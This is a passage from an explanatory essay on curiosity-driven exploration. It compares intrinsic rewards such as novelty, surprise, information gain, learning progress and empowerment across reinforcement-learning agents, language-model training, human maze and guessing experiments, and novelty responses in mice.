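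The writer Gwern Branwen replied that useful exploration is simply learned, like any other ability that raises reward. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, a version of the reply on his website, he lists the conditions for this. The environment has to be unpredictable, but not so unpredictable that learning is pointless. The agent needs a memory, a way to benefit from what it learns, and a life long enough for exploration to be worthwhile. He uses the last condition to explain why young animals are more curious than old ones. Much of this matches what Rentschler and Roberts found, except that their model seemed to explore even when its training gave no weight to later episodes.

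Gwern adds that an agent trained this way might look curious while placing "zero intrinsic value on information". It would ignore anything that could not help it, including things an observer would expect a curious agent to investigate. He also suggests that a large group of robots could explore without any of them being curious if each acted stubbornly on a different theory and they pooled the results, which is Thompson sampling across a population.

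Another commenter under Soares's post objected that a superintelligent mind may be able to explore usefully by planning, but it first has to become that intelligent. A curiosity drive helps by giving a learner something to improve at when other rewards are scarce. Norman and Clune's results partly support this objection, since their agents got stuck with plain reward. But a separate policy for exploring, with no reward for novelty, worked best. The commenter's claim is more plausible for learners that start with very little, like young animals, than as a rule for all minds.

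### What evolution selected and what the animal wants

A commenter in the same discussion gave a useful test for telling a means from an end. He noted that evolution gave him a fear of death because survival helps people have descendants, yet he would not be content to die on learning that he had a million of them. He would, however, consider dying if it achieved something he cared about. This evolutionary benefit explains why he has the fear but doesn't enter into his decisions.

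We can apply this to three agents that all try the unknown lever when they have ten pulls. One calculates the value of information, another adds a bonus of 0.2 to anything unfamiliar, and the third explores because its training rewarded exploring in similar situations. If they learn that they have only one pull, the calculating agent switches to the sure 0.6. The agent with the bonus still prefers the unknown lever, which it values at 0.7. What the third agent does depends on whether its training included cases with a single pull. Later reward could explain how all three came to explore, but only the calculating agent explores in order to get it.

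Without this distinction, the instrumental account has trouble explaining the monkeys that preferred patterns leading to new pictures, Harlow's monkeys, and Dashiell's hungry rats, which explored before they ate. A defender has to assume that these animals expected a later reward, though their experience gave them little reason to. Animals that give up food for information they cannot use are even harder to explain.

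With this distinction, the account can explain all of these cases as results of an inherited taste for novelty that sometimes operates where it is useless. But later reward explains only where the taste came from. An experimenter could try to measure the taste by offering an animal one final choice between an unknown lever worth 0.5 on average and a guaranteed reward, then raising the guaranteed reward until the animal switches to it. An exact planner would switch at 0.5. If an animal switches at 0.6, the extra 0.1 could be the value it places on finding out, or it could reflect a liking for gambles. The experimenter would have to measure that liking separately, using a lever whose odds the animal already knows.

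## What happens when novelty or learning is itself the reward?

Nobody can directly observe a monkey's rewards, but computer scientists choose the rewards for their artificial agents. They can reward an agent for novelty, surprise or learning and watch what it does, and the three rewards lead to quite different behavior.

The usual method is to add an intrinsic reward, i, to the external reward, e, at every step:

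r = e + i

The agent then learns from r with the same equations as before. If the programmers leave out e, the agent learns only from the intrinsic reward. An upper confidence bound also adds a bonus, but only to the option the agent is about to choose. An intrinsic reward raises the value of every state that leads to it, so the agent has a reason to cross familiar rooms to reach a new one.

Much of this research uses *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari video game in which the player collects keys and dodges traps across many rooms. Points are so rare that an agent has almost nothing to learn from. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

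### Counting visits

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

i = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one. The first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the formula rewards novelty in the sense of rarity.

Counting fails when the states are images, because exactly the same image hardly ever appears twice and almost every count is 1. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. A program learns to assign a probability to each image, and the pseudo-count depends on how much that probability rises when the image appears once more. If it is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

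ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if the estimated probability of an image rises from 2/10 to 3/11 after the program sees it once more, the pseudo-count is 2. If the program has already seen many similar images, its estimate will hardly change, and the pseudo-count will be large. An image can therefore count as familiar even if the agent has never seen that exact one.

### Rewarding prediction errors

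Another approach rewards the agent for wrongly predicting what happens next. If it had to predict every pixel of the next image, the unpredictable movement of leaves in a breeze would keep rewarding it forever. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid this in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* by using two neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a large set of numbers.

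The first network looks at the images before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. To do this it converts each image s into a shorter list of numbers, φ(s), called features. The features need to contain only what helps with the guess, so the network can ignore the leaves. The second network takes the current features and the action and predicts the features of the next image. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction:

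i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

φ̂(s′) is the prediction, φ(s′) is what actually came, and η sets the size of the reward. Both networks learn all the time, so a situation becomes less rewarding as the agent learns to predict it.

Pathak and colleagues tested the agent in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms, where the only external reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, it learned to find it every time with curiosity and never found it without. When it started 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, but this is limited evidence because they ran each method only three times. Agents that received random numbers in place of the prediction error never reached the vest, so the benefit did not come from just any extra reward.

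Pathak and colleagues removed all external reward from *Super Mario Bros.* The agent got through more than 30% of the first level, and it learned to dodge and kill enemies although nothing punished it for dying. They suggest that dying early limited the agent to scenes it could already predict. An agent may therefore learn to avoid harm without any negative reward, because harm keeps it from reaching anything new.

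The same agent also showed something like boredom. After training on the first level, it covered an average distance of 319 on the third. Further training on the third level, with curiosity as the only reward, reduced this to 97.5. The agent could not get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so it had almost no reward left to learn from and its skills decayed.

### Predicting a random network

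Burda and colleagues wanted a reward that falls as a scene becomes familiar and doesn't depend on predicting the future. They called their method random network distillation. They set up a neural network with random numbers inside and never changed it. This network turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x), which has no particular meaning. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the list for the images that the agent sees. The intrinsic reward is its squared error:

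i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

A network usually does better on images that resemble those it was trained on, so its error is large for unfamiliar scenes and shrinks with experience. The error is therefore another rough measure of how often a scene has been visited, without an explicit count.

An agent rewarded only for novelty regularly found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. With the game's own reward added, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same agent without the novelty bonus and 4,753 for the average human.

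Once the agent had collected the points it knew how to get, it would also jump back and forth over a moving skull, or step in and out of laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect that these moments stayed novel because it is hard to get into such danger and survive, so the agent had seldom experienced them. A reward for the unfamiliar could explain both Mario's avoidance of enemies and this agent's attraction to skulls.

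The bonus did not help much with long plans. To finish the first level, a player has to save two of the four keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier doors for immediate points. Saving the keys brought too little novelty to make up for the lost points, and the agent managed it only rarely.

### Information gain, learning progress and empowerment

The remaining rewards depend on what the agent learns or on what it can control. Information gain is the quantity in the last column of the earlier table about the two strings of letters. If q(w) is the probability the agent gave to a possible world w before an observation, and p(w) the probability afterwards, then

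i = Σ p(w) log₂ (p(w)/q(w))

with the sum running over all the possible worlds.

Learning progress is the fall in the agent's error. After an update, the agent tests its old and new predictors on the same experience and gets

i = old error − new error

Like Pathak's agent, an agent with this reward loses interest in things it has mastered, but it also loses interest in things it can't get better at.

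Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, is a reward for having influence over what one will observe. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's next actions, A, could carry about a later observation, O:

i = max [H(O) − H(O | A)]

H is uncertainty in bits, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone at a working light switch has one bit of empowerment because they can make the room light or dark, and none if the bulb fails. Unlike the other rewards, empowerment doesn't have to fall with experience, since a person who has used the switch for years can still control the light.

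### The noisy television

Pathak and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the example of an agent in front of a television showing only static. No one can predict static, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors may watch it forever.

A coin makes the arithmetic simple. Suppose a screen shows the result of a fair toss at each step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent predicts the number p. Its average squared error is

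0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

If the agent begins with p = 0.9, the error is 0.41. As it watches more tosses, p moves to 0.5 and the error falls to 0.25. The error can't fall further, because a prediction of 0.5 misses by 0.5 whichever side comes up. The agent has learned all there is to know about the coin and still earns 0.25 on every toss. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5.

Suppose the agent can instead explore a room where its error starts at 1 and halves with every step. The return from the room is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …, or about 1.8, so the agent stays with the coin.

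When learning progress is the reward, the agent explores the room, which gives a reward of 0.5 on the first step, 0.25 on the next and so on, for a return of about 0.9. The coin gives at most 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 in total, and nothing if the agent already predicts 0.5.

| Intrinsic reward | What the agent earns from the coin in the long run |
|---|---|
| Count bonus | Falls towards 0 |
| Prediction error | 0.25 per toss for ever |
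| Random network distillation | Falls to 0 |
| Information gain | 0 |
| Learning progress | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0, unless the agent can control the coin |

The coin produces only two images, which soon become familiar. Real static is a harder case for a count bonus because every image is new. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) point out in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that static can also be a problem for random network distillation.

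This problem also occurs in ordinary games. Burda and colleagues tested a version of their agent that had to predict the next scene. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so at a doorway the agent couldn't predict which room it would be in next, and crossing kept earning it a reward.

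Pathak's features give some protection. When the experimenters replaced 40% of the image with static, the agent still found the vest every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. But the features leave out only what the agent's actions don't affect, so they may not prevent the doorway trick, which depended on the agent's own movements.

Rewarding learning progress addresses the cause of the problem, but learning progress is hard to measure. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure it with images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a method based on learning progress that began to make progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

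### Where the game benchmarks stand now

The scores from 2017 and 2018 are now far behind the best, though they are hard to compare. Even at the time, it was unclear how much of the progress came from better curiosity rewards. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same improved agent and found that the older pseudo-counts did as well as newer methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, reaching about 5,000 points.

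Mhammedi and Cohan now report an average of 196,312 on that game. They report 101,972 on *Pitfall!*, where Burda's agent scored −3. Their program runs many copies of the game, and each copy makes mostly random moves for a few steps. The program then picks the copy with the most points, breaking ties by the largest random-network error. If other copies have died, it restarts them from the chosen copy's saved position. An agent later learns to follow the best routes, with the game's points as its only reward.

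Loading saved positions is a big advantage that Burda's agent didn't have, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, the search failed when Mhammedi and Cohan removed the novelty signal, even though no agent learned to maximize that signal. So novelty can direct exploration without being a reward in the reinforcement-learning sense.

Agents that have to learn from one continuous stream of play, as an animal does, are still much weaker. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an agent called Wayfarer that creates its own skills. Each skill has an intrinsic reward for moving the agent towards parts of the game that are hard to reach from where it is. The agent decides when to use each skill based on the points it expects. In *Pitfall!*, one skill crosses a deadly puddle and another jumps over holes, but neither Wayfarer nor the other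 agents in the comparison scored above zero. Human players did at least as well as all of these agents on five of ten hard games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Does the most rewarding behaviour teach the agent most?

An agent may fail at a game because its reward is poor or because it is bad at maximizing a good one. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, preprint, October 2026) separates these two causes by working out what a perfect maximizer of each reward would do.

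Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings either once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first move is a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display then goes dark. If it plays, it doesn't get this answer, but the display stays on. The display responds to button presses with digits, which the agent chooses, and colours, which are random. The agent already knows the rule the display follows. In both cases, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

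Most people would say that inspecting teaches the agent more. Viteri and colleagues make this precise. In their definition, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a procedure, possibly a random one, can turn A's record into one with the same probabilities as B's. The procedure must work to any desired accuracy in every possible world, without using information about which world is real. A may collect data for longer than B.

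Inspection passes this test. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can produce a record just like that of an agent that played by tossing coins for the display's colours and copying down the alarm as it heard it. An agent that played can't produce the record of one that inspected. Suppose it has heard nothing for 1,000 steps. Its record is the same whether the alarm will ring at step 1,001 or never, so any procedure for filling in the missing answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of those cases. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always come later. If an agent inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2.

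Several well-known rewards nevertheless favour the display:

- A count bonus favours it because the display produces more variety. Every observation in this example is a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and after inspection nearly all of them are 0. Over 64 steps, an agent that inspected can earn at most about 16 from the bonus, while one that keeps pressing the right button earns about 23.
- Surprise favours it because of the random colours. The first observation is worth two bits of surprise either way, but after that the display adds one bit every second step for as long as it is on. This is the noisy television again.
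- Empowerment favours it because the agent controls the digit. That is worth one bit each time the display responds, and nothing when the display is dark.

The total information gain does better. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ring, which provides one bit of information, and the agent prefers to get it early if it discounts the future or has limited time. The Brier gain, a related reward that sums the squared changes in the agent's beliefs, has the same effect.

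However, rewarding every change of belief can make an agent prefer to know less. In a second example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. There are 16 possible worlds, initially equally likely. Suppose the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in their probabilities. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen to 0, for a reward of 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning a single bit always earns 1, so the agent gets 3 for learning three bits one at a time and chooses that option. If the reward is information gain instead, the agent gets 4 for learning four bits and 3 for learning three, whether it learns them together or separately.

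Viteri and colleagues prove that when the reward is information gain or Brier gain, a policy that explores strictly better than another by their criterion always earns more reward. They assume that there are finitely many possible worlds, that the agent initially gives each a nonzero probability, and that it does not discount future rewards.

The guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many possible worlds. In the alarm example, an agent that never discounts and never stops gains two bits in total whether it inspects or plays, because a long silence makes it almost certain that the alarm will never ring. The agent therefore has no preference between the two. It is debatable whether this is a fault in the reward, since the criterion requires accuracy in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings extremely late, and an agent that is 99.999% sure has arguably explored enough.

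These results describe exact optima, which real agents only approximate. An agent with a count bonus might discover a great deal before it reaches the policy that maximizes the bonus. Viteri and colleagues also built a score directly from their criterion and compared it with Brier gain in 22 small sets of worlds. Their score did better in 18, but an earlier benchmark had produced no wins, and they don't claim that the score is better in general. Other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

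The alarm is a reason not to treat "curiosity" as a single reward in the intrinsic-reward account, because a monkey that values surprise and one that values information would make opposite choices at this machine.

### Evolution as a designer of rewards

Programmers pick an intrinsic reward because it helps their agents. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed that evolution does much the same for animals. They distinguish the reward that an agent learns from, r, and its fitness, F, which measures how well its whole life goes from evolution's point of view. The best reward function is the one whose owners do best on average in the environments they are likely to meet:

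r* = the r that maximizes the average of F over the lives of agents that learn from r

Under this definition, r* can differ from F. In one of their simulations, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes it could open. Fitness depended only on eating, and in one version food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward functions in that version rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with these reward functions opened boxes for half their lives without finding food, and were good at it by the time food appeared.

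The lever example from the previous section shows how selection might produce a taste for novelty. An agent that considers only its next pull always takes the sure 0.6 and gets 6.0 from ten pulls. If it also gets a bonus of 0.2 for a lever it has never tried, it values the unknown lever at 0.7, tries it, and gets 7.7 on average, so evolution would favour the bonus. If agents lived for only one pull, evolution would favour those without the bonus, since they would get 0.6 instead of 0.5 on average.

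The best size for the bonus depends on how bad the unknown lever could be. In this example, a bonus of 5 works as well as one of 0.2. But if the bad kind of lever pays −5 instead of 0, the unknown lever is worth −2 on average. An agent with the small bonus avoids it and earns an average total of 6.0 over ten pulls, while an agent with the large bonus tries it and earns 5.2. Dangerous surroundings should therefore favour weaker curiosity, or curiosity combined with some fear of the unfamiliar.

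This proposal combines the two accounts: the instrumental account explains why the agent has the bonus, and the intrinsic-reward account explains why it pulls the lever. An exact planner gets 7.7 without a bonus, so under this proposal an intrinsic reward makes up for an agent's limited foresight or slow learning. It should therefore matter most to animals that plan poorly.

The proposal can also explain too much. Almost any taste will have helped some ancestor in some environment, so a biologist who can choose the environment after seeing what an animal does can justify any behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto avoided this in their simulations by fixing the environment and the measure of fitness before searching for the best reward, which is much harder to do for a monkey.

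### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Engineers have recently tried curiosity bonuses in training language models too, and again judge them by external results. In a common form of training, the model writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes in an overview of the field that the reasoning steps earn nothing by themselves. Models often settle early on a few ways of answering and stop trying others.

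Novelty bonuses used in video games don't transfer easily to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that simple counts are unsuited to the large range of answers a language model can give, while prediction errors and random network distillation need extra networks that complicate training. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) converted each answer into a numerical code and counted how often each code came up, but most answers got the same code or a neighbouring one.

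They then used a bonus that needs no count, based on how improbable the model itself found its answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π(oₜ) is the probability the model gave to token t after the question and the tokens before it. An answer made of unlikely tokens gets a large bonus. With nothing to limit it, the model could earn reward by writing nonsense, so Dai and colleagues put a cap on the bonus:

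total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

Here r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that can change during training. Suppose κ = 4, ω = 1, and r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An unusual correct answer can then receive up to 1.25, but a wrong answer never receives more than −0.75. Among wrong answers, those the model was confident about receive the lowest rewards.

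Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Its average score was 48.2 without the bonus and 50.6 with it, but the gain depended on phasing the bonus out. When ω stayed constant, the average was still 48.2. Reducing ω steadily gave 48.7, and keeping the bonus high at first and then dropping it abruptly gave the best result.

Another bonus rewarded uncertainty. Several estimators, each trained on a different part of the data, predicted how much reward an unfinished answer would get, and the model received a larger reward where their predictions differed. With 16 estimators, the average rose from 46.5 to 48.6, but with two it barely changed.

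These effects are small. The gain of 2.5 points on each of two 30-problem competition sets is less than one extra problem per attempt. The tables give no error bars and are inconsistent about which set some of the scores belong to. Other groups add the bonus differently. For instance, *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds it only after calculating how much better each answer is than the others, so that the bonus doesn't distort the comparison.

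Dai and colleagues' first bonus, which they describe as the model's "intrinsic sense of curiosity", is closer to a reward for variety. It measures how unlikely the model was to write what it wrote, whereas surprise depends on what the world does next. A model can write something it rarely writes without finding anything out. Their uncertainty bonus fits the description better, since the estimators' disagreement shrank as training went on and was larger for questions unlike those in the training set.

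## Which intrinsic reward best predicts what people explore?

Agents with different intrinsic rewards explore differently, so psychologists can infer people's intrinsic rewards from what they explore. They work out which reward best predicts people's choices.

To do this, they build several artificial agents that differ only in their intrinsic reward and step them through a real person's session. Before each choice, every agent assigns a probability to each action, usually by a formula called softmax:

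P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the return the agent expects from action a, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The agent chooses at random if β is 0 and almost always takes the action with the highest value if β is large.

Suppose a person can open one of two doors. A novelty-seeking agent values the left door at 1 and the right at 0, and an information-seeking agent has the opposite values. With β = 1, the novelty-seeking agent opens the left door with probability 73%, and the information-seeking agent does so with probability 27%. Opening the left door once is only weak evidence for novelty seeking, but ten such choices in a row would favour it by about 22,000 to 1.

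Researchers choose the values of β and the agent's other settings that make the recorded choices most probable. An agent with many settings can match some choices by luck, so researchers often test it on people left out of the fit, a method called cross-validation.

### Novelty in a maze of pictures

Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, asked 12 people to find a goal picture in a maze made of pictures, using four buttons to move between them. Seven pictures formed a path to the goal. At each of them, one button led a step forward, one did nothing and two led to "trap" pictures, from which the only way out was back to the start of the path. Someone pressing at random would need about 10,000 presses to reach the goal. The participants needed 118 on average the first time, although they had no indication of when they were getting closer.

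Novelty seeking could explain this. The traps soon become familiar while the pictures near the goal stay rare, so an agent that seeks rare pictures moves towards the goal before it has found it. In the first search, where chance was 25%, the novelty-seeking agent predicted 51% of the presses and the best surprise-seeking agent predicted 46%. An agent with no intrinsic reward, which explored because its initial reward estimates were high for every action, predicted 36% at best.

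The agent without an intrinsic reward prefers buttons it has rarely pressed. The novelty-seeking agent will press a familiar button if it leads to a rare picture several steps later. People behaved more like the novelty-seeking agent.

After five searches, Xu and colleagues swapped two of the pictures without warning. Their model matched how quickly people adapted only if surprising events made it learn faster, so surprise can still change behaviour without being a reward.

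In this maze, seeking novelty was also a good way to find the goal. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore added a region where it was not. Partway along the path, one button led at random to any of 50 other pictures. From each of these, one button always led back to the path and the other two led to another of the 50, like changing channels on the noisy television.

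Participants had to reach a goal picture five times. They knew that there were three, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but in practice each person only ever reached one of them, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The 57 people in the analysis therefore formed three groups, and only those who had found 4 francs could not hope for more.

The 2-franc group spent the most time among the random pictures, and their searches did not get shorter with practice. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures. They were probably not lost, because when participants later drew a map of the pictures, at least 75% got each link on the path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

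An agent that seeks information gain should lose interest once it has learned that the buttons lead to random pictures, but one that seeks novelty may stay interested. This is because Modirshanechi and colleagues measured novelty by each picture's share of all visits. If half of a person's visits are to the random region, each of its 50 pictures gets 1% of all visits, while each of the eight other pictures gets about 6%. In cross-validation, novelty seeking was the best model for most participants, and information gain came second. The novelty-seeking model predicted more than 40% of presses in the first search and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% expected by chance.

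This is good evidence about which candidate reward fits best, but weaker evidence against the instrumental account. People who had found only 2 francs had a reason to keep searching, and the random region was where they were still meeting unfamiliar pictures. The 4-franc group is a better test, but it had only 17 members. The researchers also excluded four people for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc goal, and some of them may have been the keenest explorers.

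### Progress and control

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people played an online guessing game with four families of monsters. On each turn they picked a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. The monster's appearance determined the answer in three families, by rules of increasing difficulty, and the answer was random in the fourth. After 15 practice turns with each family, participants had 250 free choices and received the same payment however well they did.

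About half the participants were told to learn as much as possible for a test. They spent 37% of their turns on the family that nobody could learn, compared with 23% for the others, who preferred the easiest family.

Ten and colleagues modelled the value of a family as a weighted sum of a person's accuracy on the last 15 turns with it and their learning progress, which is the difference in accuracy between the earlier and later parts of those turns. For more than 70% of people in each group, this model did better than a model with only one of the two. Its average score was 492, compared with 693 for random choice (lower is better, and the score penalises extra parameters). That score corresponds to a typical probability of about 38% for the family a person chose, compared with 25% for guessing.

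The weights complicate the conclusion that progress is rewarding. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups, and it varied so much that many people must have had a negative weight, meaning they tended to choose families in which they were making less progress. Among people who preferred difficult families, 64% of those whose choices depended mainly on progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those guided mainly by low accuracy. Seeking progress may have helped by keeping them away from the random family. But fast learners also have more progress to follow, so their faster learning could partly explain why their choices depended on progress.

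*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) separated the decision to leave an environment from the decision where to go next. Participants moved freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. They tended to stay while they were learning quickly. When they left, both the learning progress they expected elsewhere and the novelty of what they would see affected where they went next.

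Young children show a similar pattern. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds guess where characters would hide in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and those that offered more learning progress.

Evidence from a game about alchemy supports empowerment, the reward for having influence over what happens next. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports, in a short summary of work by Brändle and colleagues (2023), that adults tended to create elements that made more reactions available. Novelty alone would not explain this preference, because a new element that reacts with ten others is no more novel than one that reacts with none, but it gives the player more to do.

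### Why the studies name different winners

Each study could identify only the best of the rewards it compared. Modirshanechi and colleagues compared novelty, surprise and information gain, but not empowerment. Ten and colleagues focused on accuracy and progress. They left novelty out of their main model because, in their game, a family's novelty depended only on how often the person had already chosen it. A model that used novelty to predict choices would therefore be using past choices to predict later ones, which can describe a habit without explaining it.

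The tasks also gave people different things to seek. The picture mazes had many places to discover but no skill with a visible score. The monster game had a score, but all four families were familiar after the practice turns. Instructions also affected people's choices. Those preparing for a test tended to choose families on which their accuracy was low, and the others families on which their accuracy was high.

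"Learning progress" can mean improvement, with declines counted as negative, or the size of any change in performance. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue for the second definition in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*. Suppose a rule changes and a person's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. Their progress is −20 points under the first definition, so they should leave the task, but 20 points under the second, so they should stay.

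Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, suggest a deeper reason for the disagreement. If curiosity exists because it is useful, the most useful reward may differ between environments. They simulated agents, each driven by one of six intrinsic rewards, in 135 kinds of artificial environment made of rooms and corridors. They measured how quickly each agent found every place, how accurately it learned where actions lead, and how evenly it spread its visits. Visiting places evenly is useful in a changing world because an agent that neglects a place will miss anything new there.

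Information gain was generally best for finding places and learning where actions lead, and novelty was best for visiting places evenly, but the layout could reverse this ranking. Novelty seeking works better when many actions lead back to the same few places, because an agent that seeks information tries every action and so keeps returning there. When a path has many branches, a novelty-seeking agent may follow one and miss the others. Xu's maze had a single path and many ways into the traps, a layout that favours novelty. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating that experiment in a maze with many branches.

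One proposal is that novelty and information gain are the two main components of curiosity. Agents that gave them equal weight came close to the best score on all three measures in every kind of environment. Agents that mixed the two also did well at finding external rewards, including one that appeared late and without warning.

The proposal fits the finding by Poli and colleagues that both progress and novelty affect people's choices. But the simulations show which rewards would be useful to an agent, and people don't necessarily have those rewards. The simulated agents also had perfect memory and planned ahead, while Xu's participants seemed to plan very little and rely mostly on values learned by trial and error. The setup of the simulations also matters for empowerment, which did badly because the agents expected little control in places they had never seen, whereas most studies of empowerment,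 including Brändle's, assume that the agent already knows roughly what its actions do.

### From a good fit to a mechanism

Different intrinsic rewards are often correlated. When Gruaz and colleagues had an agent move at random and calculated the rewards it would have received, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. Both are high for an action the agent has never tried, so we can't tell from most choices in such an environment which of the two a person is seeking.

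Lidayan and colleagues let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools, for up to 20 minutes with no goal or score. Adults who achieved more in the game also had higher empowerment, information gain and entropy, a measure of how varied their situations were. The researchers suggest that all three may motivate exploration.

But agents trained on a reward based on information gain scored higher on empowerment than the children did, even though they weren't rewarded for empowerment. Agents trained on a reward based on entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents. A high score on one of these measures is therefore a poor guide to what an agent is seeking. Part of the link between empowerment and achievement also comes from how the researchers calculated empowerment. They added it up over all the situations a player had experienced,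 and players who get further experience more situations.

Xu and Modirshanechi used a better check, called model recovery. They simulated participants driven by a known intrinsic reward and confirmed that their method identified it. This shows that the experiment can tell the candidate rewards apart, but people may be following a rule that matches none of the candidates.

The novelty model of Modirshanechi and colleagues could also be overfitted, because it had 27 adjustable parameters. They fitted the strength of novelty seeking separately for each of the three groups, so the model can reproduce the finding that people who had found less money explored more, but does not explain why. Cross-validation guards against fitting noise, but the held-out people had all done the same task, so it did not test whether the model predicts exploration in other tasks. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe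 their model as a summary of behaviour and say they cannot be confident that it is how people decide.

If researchers can also mix several rewards and choose new weights for every task and person, they can fit almost any exploration, and the intrinsic-reward account merely redescribes what people did. Using the same weights for everyone is also a poor solution. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (2024) warns that group results can obscure the mechanisms at work in individuals. If half the participants seek novelty and half seek progress, the average is a mixture that describes none of them. As with the monkeys' preference for new pictures, researchers should estimate each person's weights in one task and test whether they predict what that person explores in another.

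### Tasks that separate the candidates

The second task should be one where the candidate rewards lead to different behaviour. Gruaz and colleagues designed environments with four kinds of room: rooms where actions have partly random results, rooms with many entrances, rooms with many exits, and ordinary rooms. Once the agents knew the whole layout, they behaved quite differently from one another.

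| What the agent seeks | Where it spends its time |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Almost evenly across all places |
| Surprise | Mostly in the room with random results |
| Information gain | No preference, since there is nothing left to learn |
| Empowerment | Mostly in the room with many ways out |

Reducing the number of pictures in the maze's random region from 50 to two would also help distinguish novelty seeking from surprise seeking and information seeking. Both pictures would soon be among the most familiar in the maze, so people who seek novelty should stop going there. People who seek surprise should keep going, because they still couldn't predict which picture would come next. People who seek information gain should lose interest in both versions. Researchers could fit a model to each person's choices in the 50-picture version, then use it to predict who will stay away from the random region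 before running the two-picture version.

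## Why do animals approach a new object, retreat and come back?

An animal that approaches a strange object might find food or be killed, whereas people exploring a maze of pictures risk only a few wasted button presses. Many animals approach the object, retreat and then return. Approach and avoidance are literal movements here, so reward and harm should explain this behavior well. But a reward for novelty can't by itself explain neophobia, the fear of new things, because it makes every new thing more attractive.

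### Tail behind, then tail exposed

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let 26 mice get used to an empty arena for two days, then put an object in it. An overhead camera tracked each mouse's nose, ears and tail. In the first ten minutes, every mouse kept its tail farther from the object than its nose throughout each visit. Only some mice later exposed their tails to the object. The researchers call the early visits risk assessment and the later, less guarded ones engagement.

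Mice that spent less time near the object on the first day also tended to spend less time there on the second (the correlation was 0.87). The time they had spent in the same part of the empty arena did not predict how long they spent near the object.

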